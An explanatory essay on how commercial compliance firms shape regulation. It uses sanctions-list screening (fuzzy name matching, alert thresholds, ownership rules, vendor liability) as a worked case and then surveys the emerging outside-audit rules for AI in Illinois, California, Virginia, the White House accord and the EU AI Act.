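# How Commercial Compliance Firms Shape What AI Regulation Achieves

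## How a rule reaches a company through compliance firms

A compliance intermediary is a firm that stands between a rule-maker and a company bound by the rule, and interprets the rule or checks or certifies the company's compliance. Banks, exporters and manufacturers buy much of their legal compliance from such firms, including lists of people they may not deal with, software that searches those lists, identity checks on new customers, investigations of a buyer's owners, audits and certificates. The rule-maker usually states a general duty. How a company carries out that duty day to day depends heavily on the products it has bought and the settings their makers chose. Legislators and regulators working on artificial intelligence have begun to give the same kinds of firms a role in their rules.

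Economic sanctions are an older, well-documented case of this arrangement. Sanctions lists, published by governments and international bodies, name people and organisations with whom dealings are restricted. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the American lists, and the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United Nations Security Council keep their own. Banks and payment companies may not serve anyone on the lists that bind them. A large bank has too many customers for staff to check each name by hand, so it uses screening software, which compares customers or transactions with the lists and raises an alert when a name is a close match.

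### One check from start to finish

Suppose a government restricts dealings with a businessman named Dzhamal Orveyev. (He and his companies are invented.) Officials choose how to spell his name in Latin letters, which dates of birth and aliases to publish, and which aliases to mark as weak. A weak alias is a nickname, or a name so common that a search for it would mostly return other people.

Few of the banks that must now avoid Orveyev will work from the government's file alone. Outside vendors often supply and maintain the lists, according to the *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019) from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen large international banks. A vendor merges the lists of several governments, removes duplicates and adds spellings from other languages. It may also add companies in which the listed person holds shares. This work takes judgment. If an American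 entry and a European entry have nearly the same name and birth dates one day apart, someone at the vendor has to decide whether they describe the same person. OpenSanctions, a supplier of merged lists, has started testing language models on that question, according to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). One model acts as the analyst, and a second acts as a senior reviewer and looks for reasons to distrust the first. If they disagree, a person decides. The vendor also decides how quickly to send out updates, and the bank's software won't recognize Orveyev's name until the update arrives.

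The bank's compliance staff then configure the search by choosing which lists to use, which customer records to compare, and whether to require identical names or accept similar ones. They can also exempt people whom analysts have already cleared, so that the same false alarm does not recur every night. They decide, too, whether to screen against weak aliases. The Wolfsberg Group does not expect banks to do so, and Latvijas Banka (2024), Latvia's central bank, describes an institution that stopped because the false alarms were overwhelming its system. Finally, the staff set a threshold. The software scores each comparison for resemblance, commonly from 0 to 100, and issues an alert only when the score reaches the threshold.

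Now a man opens an account under the name Jamal Orveev. If his score is too low to trigger an alert, no one looks at the case. If an alert appears, it goes to a first-level analyst. According to Huyut's *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), the analyst asks whether the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry, and whether the name is different or just a different spelling of the same one. The analyst then clears the alert or passes it to a second-level investigator. Much of the outcome depends on the bank's written policy, which sets how large a discrepancy counts as a conflict. Huyut built a test set of invented customers in which half of the listed people had slightly wrong birth dates, such as a day and month swapped. On this set, a rule that escalated only exact date matches let 49 percent of the listed people through.

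Some months later an auditor, from another department or an outside firm, samples the files. The auditor chooses how many to draw and what standard to apply. In practice the standard is often the bank's own policy, so the auditor checks whether the analyst recorded a reason and whether the policy allows it. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, asks for a standing quality check of this sort on the accuracy and detail of alert reviews. Sampling alerts leaves a large gap, because customers who scored below the software's threshold have no file. To look for missed matches, the auditor must test the software itself, for instance by entering altered versions of listed names and counting how many it flags.

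### How two spellings become a score

Fuzzy matching accepts near-identical names instead of requiring exact ones. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes the measures in common use. The simplest is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

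The list has "Dzhamal Orveyev" and the customer wrote "Jamal Orveev". Both are reasonable spellings of the same name in Latin letters. Four edits turn the first into the second: deleting the D, the z and the y, and changing the h to a J. The longer string has 15 characters, counting the space, so four edits alter about 27 percent of it, and the similarity score is 73 out of 100.

An unrelated customer called Dzhamal Orleyev would score 93, because his name differs from the list entry by one character in 15. With the threshold at 85, the bank would investigate him and open an account for the listed man.

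Whether an alert appears also depends on the names the vendor lists. If the vendor had added "Jamal Orveyev" to the entry as an alias, the customer's spelling would be one edit away from a 13-character string and would score 92, which would trigger the alert without any change to the software.

Other measures change the result but don't remove the difficulty. Jaro-Winkler counts matching characters and gives extra weight to agreement at the start of a name, which doesn't help when one name begins with D and the other with J. Soundex compares names by how they sound. OFAC uses both in the free search tool on its website (OFAC, *Sanctions List Search Tool*), and it added another algorithm in a January 2021 upgrade (OFAC, *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*). The tool's fuzzy logic applies only to the name field (OFAC, *How does Sanctions List Search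 work?*, 2021).

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested how well name searches handle transliteration by taking people from the UK and EU lists and rewriting their names as a Turkish bank would record them, so that Abd al-Rahman became Abdurrahman. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 found all the exact names, but only 69 percent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names and 90.5 percent of the Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names. A second search, which compared numerical representations of the names produced by an AI model, raised the two figures to 74 and 96 percent. The exact percentages should not carry much weight, because rules generated the spellings and real customers will spell less regularly, but the gap between 100 and 69 percent is too wide for that to explain.

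### Where to set the threshold

A bank can catch more listed people by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false positives, which are alerts on people who are not the restricted party. The numbers in the following example are invented, but screening staff would recognise proportions like these. A bank has one million customers, 50 of whom are on a sanctions list, and each alert concerns one customer.

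| | Loose setting | Tight setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Listed customers caught | 48 | 35 |
| Missed matches | 2 | 15 |
| False positives | 19,952 | 965 |
| Alerts per listed customer caught | 417 | 29 |

The loose setting flags only 2 percent of customers who aren't on the list, but listed people are so rare that false alerts still outnumber correct ones by more than 400 to one. Moving from the tight setting to the loose one catches 13 more listed people and produces 19,000 more alerts, or roughly 1,460 for each additional person caught. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing them would take one analyst about 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. The loose setting can catch at most 48 listed people, and alert fatigue may lower that number. Osterrieder (2026) warns in lecture notes on screening that someone who has dismissed hundreds of strangers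 in a row may dismiss the next name as well.

The bank never sees this table. It knows how many alerts it had and what the analysts cost, but not that 50 of its customers were listed. It therefore cannot tell 2 missed matches from 15 unless someone tests the system or a regulator names a customer it missed. The bank pays for a loose setting every month in analysts' time, but it may never pay for the matches a tight setting misses.

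No authority sets the match threshold for American banks. Users of the government's search tool set it with a slider that starts at 100, an exact match, and OFAC declines to recommend a setting. The default is 84 percent in LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search*. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default of 0.7 for one of its scoring models. Most customers choose 80 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, a help page for screening software. These numbers come from different formulas, so 84 in one product may be looser than 80 in another. A bank that keeps the default in effect lets a software company make a decision that the law leaves to the bank. If the bank changes the default, it will find a figure that most other customers use easier to defend.

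Allen and Hatfield measured the trade-off on 2,756 pairs of organisation names and addresses. As they raised the threshold from 80 to 95, a larger share of the fuzzy matches was genuine, but the software found a much smaller share of the genuine matches. Averaged over those thresholds, large language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found about 11 percent more true matches. However, they took about three minutes to check 400 pairs, which the fuzzy methods finished in about seven milliseconds, so Allen and Hatfield suggest sending them only the doubtful cases. The test has two weaknesses. A language model wrote the near-miss spellings, which may have made them easier for other language models to recognise. The test also left out personal names because Allen and Hatfield considered judging phonetic transliterations a separate problem, which is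 the problem in Orveyev's case.

Better matching is still worth having. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia, Lindenberg and colleagues (2026) measure matching with F1, which combines the two shares that Allen and Hatfield traded off. They point out that raising F1 from 91 to 99 percent at every regulated bank means noticeably fewer missed designations and a large saving in analysts' hours. At the clearing stage, three AI models that Huyut tested sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per thousand to the second level, against 24.4 for a simple date rule. But the models also cleared 1.6 to 2.2 percent of the listed people who had raised an alert, while the date rule cleared none once Huyut had removed some wrongly built test cases.

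### Companies that are on no list

A name search misses restricted parties that are not listed. OFAC uses the term "blocked person" for someone whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. Under the 50 percent rule, an entity is itself a blocked person if one or more blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, even if its own name is not on any list. The current American form of the rule dates from OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014).

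OFAC explains the word "indirectly" with an example. With Orveyev in place of its "Blocked Person X", he owns 50 percent of Company A, which owns 50 percent of Company B.

A blocked person holds half of A, so A is blocked. A is now a blocked person itself and holds half of B, so B is blocked too.

The test applies separately at each link in the chain, so multiplying the two stakes to get 25 percent would wrongly clear Company B. The order of the stakes also matters. If Orveyev owns 25 percent of Company C, and C owns all of Company D, his economic share of D is again 25 percent. But because he owns less than half of C, C is not blocked and the rule does not carry through to D. Two listed people who own 30 and 20 percent of the same company together reach the 50 percent threshold, but the company drops below it if the second sells one share in a hundred.

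OFAC's 2014 guidance advises caution with companies in which blocked persons hold a significant minority stake, such as 49 percent, or which they control by other means, because OFAC may list those companies later. In the EU, banks have to assess control as well as ownership.

A bank that has only the government's list cannot tell that Orveyev is an owner of Company B. To find that out, somebody has to collect shareholder records from company registers, work out which records refer to the same person, and trace the ownership stakes upward. OFAC urges "appropriate due diligence" on ownership, meaning the inquiry a company is expected to make before a deal, beyond checking a name against a list. When a company picks a data supplier, it usually settles how many registers to search, how far up the ownership chain to go, and what to do about a shareholder in a country with no public register.

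### What the firms sell and who answers for their errors

Five kinds of firm have a hand in all this, and large companies often combine several of them.

List vendors sell merged and enriched lists, usually by subscription, either to the bank or to a software maker that builds them into its own product. Screening software makers sell the scoring engine, the alert queue and the record of what the analyst did with each alert. They advertise their products partly as a way to catch people and partly as a way to show the work that was done. Descartes, for example, offers customers the Wolfsberg guidance as a benchmark for their screening and promises that they will be able to show regulators how their screening compares with it.

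Identity checkers check whether the person opening an account is who he claims to be, a step that comes before screening. This is part of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which also cover who owns a customer and what it wants the product for. Identity checking and screening have become less distinct. In *AI in Sanctions and PEP Screening* (2026), the identity-check vendor Sumsub pitches doing both together. "PEP" stands for politically exposed persons, such as ministers and their families.

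Due-diligence investigators sell information about a company's owners, business partners, lawsuits and press coverage. Some write reports on single companies, while others sell access to very large databases. Sayari's case study *Top 3 U.S. Bank* (2026) advertises a database of more than 10.6 billion source records. Sayari presents less wasted analyst time as the main benefit, and also promises that every cleared alert now has a documented chain of evidence.

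Auditors and certifiers come last. In an audit, someone outside the responsible team makes a structured check against a stated standard and reports the results. Certification is a formal statement that a company or product meets a standard. Specialists also test the screening software. AML Analytics' sales page *EBA Guidelines on restrictive measures* advertises tests that need no client data and come with documentation ready for the regulator.

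In sanctions work the bank pays for all five, directly or through another supplier, and it also carries the liability. United States sanctions law imposes strict liability, so a forbidden payment is a breach even if the bank neither intended it nor was careless. A bank that pays a sanctioned person is therefore in breach even if it missed the match because its vendor left out an alias. Vixio's *EBA Unveils Final Guidelines To Strengthen EU Sanctions Compliance* reports that the European Banking Authority similarly leaves ultimate responsibility with banks, and wants them to investigate possible matches at once and document their decisions. The vendor usually owes its customer only what their contract promises, and vendors write those contracts carefully.

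Strict liability gives a bank a reason to want software that works. But OFAC also considers how a company screened when it decides how severely to penalize it. The commentary *OFAC Lists FAQ 892* cites OFAC's case against the payments company Payoneer, in which "weak algorithms" counted as an aggravating factor. A bank therefore buys from these firms both to catch listed people and to have evidence of careful screening if it misses one. A poor product with thorough records serves the second purpose for a long time, since a missed match may take years to come to light.

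### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

Political scientists and lawyers have a general account of arrangements like this one. In the usual model of regulation, a regulator makes rules for a target. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party between them, making the model regulator-intermediary-target, or R-I-T. It defines an intermediary as any actor that works directly or indirectly with a regulator to affect what the target does. An intermediary may be a company, a charity, a government agency or even a state. In Orveyev's case, OFAC is the regulator, the bank is the target, and the vendors and auditors are intermediaries.

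Regulators accept or seek out intermediaries for four things that Abbott and colleagues identify: operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy. Operational capacity is the staff, systems and access to companies that a regulator lacks. Expertise includes knowing how the regulated company's business runs in practice. Independence, which comes in degrees, makes a monitor's findings credible. Legitimacy is the willingness of companies and the public to accept a judgment from the intermediary that they might not accept from the government. A list vendor is strong on capacity and expertise. Independence and legitimacy matter much more for an auditor or certifier, whose product is a statement that other people have to believe.

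Intermediaries also differ by who brings them in. Sometimes the regulator does. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, enlists bodies to accredit the private auditors who monitor food imports. Sometimes the regulated company does, as when it hires an outside auditor because a rule requires one. Sometimes there is no formal arrangement, as when a regulator requires companies to publish information and expects campaigners to read it and apply pressure. Sanctions screening falls between the last two cases. Banks hire the vendors, but OFAC does not license them or tell banks to use them. The market grew up after OFAC published sanctions lists and issued fines.

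Abbott and colleagues add that an intermediary may have to interpret and adapt a rule so much that it becomes a secondary regulator, whether or not it intended to. They expect regulators to rely on intermediaries most where a rule is broad or vague. Sanctions law fits this pattern awkwardly, because it clearly prohibits dealings with Orveyev but barely specifies how to comply. The default threshold of 84 is part of the method the law leaves open.

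Capture here means one party dominating another, so that the dominated party can no longer do its regulatory job freely. With three parties, capture can occur in four directions.

In the familiar form of regulatory capture, a regulated company captures its regulator. Intermediaries such as compliance firms can make this harder because they may notice and speak up. But the company may instead capture the intermediary and use it to give the regulator advice that favors the company on how the rules should change, or to apply the existing rules leniently. This is easiest where the company pays the intermediary and can shop around, since it needs only one lenient firm in the market. Auditor rotation, accreditation and auditors' concern for their reputations may reduce the risk.

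The intermediary may also capture the regulator. It knows more than the regulator about how the rule works in practice, and it can press for rules that increase demand for its services or suit its way of working. Inspection firms, for example, prefer document audits to site visits, which cost more and give less consistent results, and they urge regulators towards requirements that an auditor can check on paper. Lastly, the regulator may dominate the intermediary, which can keep a monitor honest but can also leave a body that exists mainly to make the regulator appear active. In their closing article, *Enriching the RIT framework* (2017), Abbott and colleagues stress how much depends on the way intermediaries are selected and on who selects them.

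The model sorts these possibilities but does not predict which will occur. Predicting that requires knowing what each party stands to lose. A factory that wants a safety certificate to sell its goods gains from a lenient certifier, at least until an accident such as a fire. A bank under strict liability gains less from lenient screening software, because the bank pays the fine for a missed match. But it does gain from a shared view of what counts as reasonable screening. Thirteen banks wrote the Wolfsberg guidance, a software maker sells it back to companies as a benchmark, and those companies present the result to regulators. OpenSanctions has reverse-engineered the scoring in OFAC's search tool and has offered it to customers as a matching option since June 2026, although OFAC recommends no threshold for its own tool.

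## Which AI rules already depend on outside firms

Unlike sanctions laws, AI laws often give outside firms an explicit role, but so far they have rarely required anyone to use one. Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to undergo an independent audit, starting in 2028. California and Virginia are preparing for a profession of AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. The European Union requires outside checks for certain AI products and lets the makers of most others do their own.

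### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Illinois is the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The audit duty applies to any "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

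The developer picks and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. No state office approves auditors. A developer may keep the same auditor for a decade or drop one it dislikes after a year.

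The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section mainly requires the developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. The legislators listed ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of the model's weights, and risks from the developer's own internal use. The developer has to describe its approach to each topic, but the legislators set no thresholds or minimum safeguards.

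Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model raises novices' success rate by more than 30 points (an invented figure). An auditor who finds that the company skipped the test, or released a model at 40 points without the safeguards, must report a material deviation. An auditor who thinks 30 points is recklessly high is in a weaker position, because the Act calls for recommendations on how the developer ensures compliance, not on how strict its limits are. If the developer then raises its limit to 50, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next audit will use 50. A bank's auditor is in much the same position when the standard for clearing alerts is the bank's own policy.

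The law itself sets part of the standard, though. The developer's framework has to address all ten topics, and the developer must review it every year. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's emergency management agency summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The most demanding clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's management of it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. To check this clause properly, an auditor has to compare the company's public safety claims with its internal test results. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real power.

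It is hard to predict how thorough a given auditor will be. The Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have these for financial statements, but few exist for frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes assessing AI systems as an open technical problem, with little agreement even on which risks matter most.

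The audit mostly excludes developers' duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15 and the audit covers Section 10. The auditor checks incident reporting only through the promises a developer makes in its framework about identifying and responding to incidents.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. The same redactions apply if officials ask for the report itself. The legislators apparently expected officials to sometimes hold unredacted copies, since they exempted such copies from freedom-of-information requests, but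 the audit clause does not require the developer to provide one.

A bad report carries no penalty of its own, but the Attorney General can sue over the conduct behind it. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Nobody else can sue under the Act. For the smallest company the Act covers, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The publicity may hurt more, if the passage describing the violation isn't redacted.

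### California and Virginia: auditors first, duties perhaps later

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which predates the Illinois law, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework much like the one in Illinois, but nobody from outside has to check it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's law and parts of the EU's AI Act with California's because they also have developers assess and disclose their own risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the Illinois audit has no counterpart in California or New York.

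California moved to regulate AI auditors themselves on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. In California, these are AI auditors that the agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems.

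The agency will have to consider an applicant's staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The applicant also proposes the benchmarks and methods it wants to use, so much of the standard will come from the organisation that applies it. Working groups will advise on the criteria and must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency also has to set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses.

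Legislators specified in the law that no developer has to hire one of these organisations and that failing to meet a standard creates no liability by itself. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard offers the developer modest help. It counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The designated organisations report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

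The companion bill, AB 1405, is stricter with auditors. It creates a state register and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on or testified about several of these bills, likens AI auditors to the big accounting firms. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the bill as law since 9 September. Because many frontier developers are based in California, the firms that audit them for Illinois will probably have to register in California.

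The two laws so far set out a procedure for developing standards for independent AI audits, although Ramos, reporting on the signing, says the governor's office described them as the nation's first such standards. The California agency's deadline for its criteria is the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, so unless the agency finishes early, Illinois's first auditors will start work without them.

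Virginia is at an earlier stage, with no licensed independent verification organisations and no requirement to use one. The state enacted HB 797, which directs its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing these organisations and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

The companies that the Illinois law will cover have meanwhile made a promise with a much earlier date. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

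*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. Trump called the accord morally binding, though it creates no legal requirement, and said that AI companies should police themselves.

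The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the document at greatest length. The outsider's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so, as in Illinois, an auditor can report that a control doesn't work as designed but has no agreed basis for reporting that the design is too weak.

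Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the signatories also did not define who may do the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and a firm that helped design a developer's controls could later audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from strict entry requirements, but these omissions are clear from the wording. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two trades. Evaluators know how models behave and how attackers work, while auditors know governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

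The administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published what they had agreed, with dates attached. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for auditors to finish any work.

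Under these dates, a company oddly has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor will apply. The board committee may then meet to review compliance before the auditor has tested anything. The description of the auditor's job has also shifted. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety is a bigger task than checking whether a company's controls run as intended, and the published commitments don't make clear which the companies will buy.

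The company chooses the auditor, the board reads the report, and the accord has no provision for publishing it or sending it to the government. If the report is bad, the board decides the remedy. The accord may still have an indirect legal effect. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. In Illinois, developers must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and auditors must also follow best practices. The practices the six companies agree on are likely candidates for both requirements.

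### The European Union: notified bodies for some, self-assessment for most

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows the pattern of European product safety law. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its maker has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The maker carries out this process, called a conformity assessment, alone for some systems, but for others it needs a notified body, an often commercial organisation that a government has designated to assess products before sale.

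When AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices and lifts, the notified body that assesses the product under existing law must now check the AI requirements too. The EU AI Act also classes as high-risk a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In every area except biometrics, makers assess their own systems without a notified body. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers therefore signs its own declaration of conformity. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the seven self-assessed areas.

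Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception, and whether their makers must use an outside assessor depends on harmonised standards. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and industry experts do much of the drafting. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the matching requirement of the Act. A maker of biometric systems that has applied the standards in full may assess its own system or go to a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the maker has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body, so late standards mean more work for outside assessors.

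CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for the standards, and this delay was a large part of the case for postponing the high-risk rules. Under the Act as passed, those rules would have applied to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

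The maker chooses and pays the notified body, as developers do with auditors in Illinois, but a notified body has more power than an Illinois auditor. It examines the technical documentation and the maker's quality management, can get access to training data, and issues the certificate the maker needs to sell the system lawfully. The certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the listed uses. An applicant must declare that it has not applied to another notified body at the same time, and a notified body that refuses approval must tell the others. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor than it will be in Illinois, where a developer can change auditors without telling anybody why.

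None of this applies to frontier models as such. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but they don't need a certificate. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further and commits its signatories to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for qualified ones and found none. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines. It may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, in which case the Commission, rather than the developer, would choose the evaluators.

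### Private standards waiting to be adopted

Most of these rules leave the audit criteria to be set later, and private bodies already sell standards for auditing AI. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting faults. A commercial certifier examines the organisation and issues a certificate, usually for three years with yearly follow-up visits. The certifier checks how a company manages its AI and does not certify that any particular model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs.

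AIUC-1 is newer and more technical. It comes from AIUC, a start-up that also deals in insurance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, have announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on the security and related controls of a company that handles other firms' data. The package includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. A customer deciding whether to let an agent into its systems would learn more from this package than from a management certificate, but the package does not test for catastrophic risk from a frontier model.

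Neither standard is law, but both can shape legal requirements. When California's agency writes its criteria, it must consider existing standards from auditing and assurance organisations and align with them where practicable. It must also accept audits done for similar purposes where practicable, so a company that already holds a certificate could argue for reusing it. The Transparency Coalition describes the voluntary risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST as the baseline that state lawmakers are building on. In Europe, a company can't simply present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of conformity with the AI Act, and the European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for quality management.

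### Could Washington override the states?

Congress could override the Illinois audit requirement before the audits start. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation overriding them. The order could not itself repeal state laws, and those of California, Illinois and Virginia remain law.

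Two House texts from the summer of 2026 would put frontier AI rules into federal law, but neither has passed. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An auditor who had to apply this definition would judge the substance of a developer's decisions, which the Illinois auditor mostly does not do. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 22 July, defines a critical safety incident almost as Illinois does, but it counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody has been killed or hurt.

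In Illinois, the state agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's Act or stricter, and a developer may then comply with that instead. One condition is that the federal rule requires independent audits that cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit clause barely covers. The White House accord would not qualify because it imposes no requirements. The condition protects outside audits only as long as Congress leaves states free to set it.

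### Which rules require, invite or omit an outside check

The table sorts the rules by whether a company can lawfully do without the outsider.

| Rule | Who is checked | Yardstick | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside check required** | | | |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Mainly the developer's own framework, plus disclosure and honesty rules | Partly public report; possible suit by the Attorney General |
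| EU AI Act, notified-body route | AI in certain regulated products; biometric systems unless the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The Act's requirements, usually through harmonised standards | No certificate, no lawful sale |
| **Outside check invited** | | | |
| White House accord, auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Six signatory companies | The company's own controls | Left to the board |
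| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Any company that volunteers | Criteria not yet written | No penalty under the law; the audit may be evidence in a lawsuit |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the largest general-purpose models that sign it | Commitments in the code | Questions from the AI Office |
| **No outside check** | | | |
| California SB 53 and New York's frontier law | Large frontier developers | The developer's own assessments and disclosures | No outside report to act on |
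| EU AI Act, self-assessed uses | Makers of systems for hiring, credit, education and similar | The Act's requirements, as the maker applies them | The maker must correct the fault itself |

New York City's rule on hiring tools, which requires employers to get a yearly bias audit, belongs in the first group. California's AB 1405 and Virginia's study concern auditors but don't give developers a reason to hire one. American export rules on AI chips and cloud computing generally leave sellers to check their customers, and sellers can choose what outside help to buy.

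The boundaries can move without any change in the law. A biometric system leaves the first group once its maker can apply a complete set of harmonised standards. A voluntary audit in California could become hard to avoid if insurers or large customers start asking for one.

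## The case that private checkers make rules enforceable

Governments give private firms a part in enforcement because their own offices lack expertise and access. An office that supervises frontier developers needs people who can tell a good safety test from a poor one, but these developers pay such people far more than a civil service can. The office also needs to see unreleased models, test results and training data. Companies hesitate to share these with officials, who may have to disclose them or may use them in court.

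A specialist firm avoids some of these limits. Its clients' fees let it pay industry salaries, and it can sign a confidentiality agreement, as accountants do. Because it serves many clients, it can take a technique that defeated one developer's safeguards and try it on another's model. It also has a government licence or a reputation for honest reports to lose. If all of that holds, a rule is more enforceable with private checkers than with public inspectors alone.

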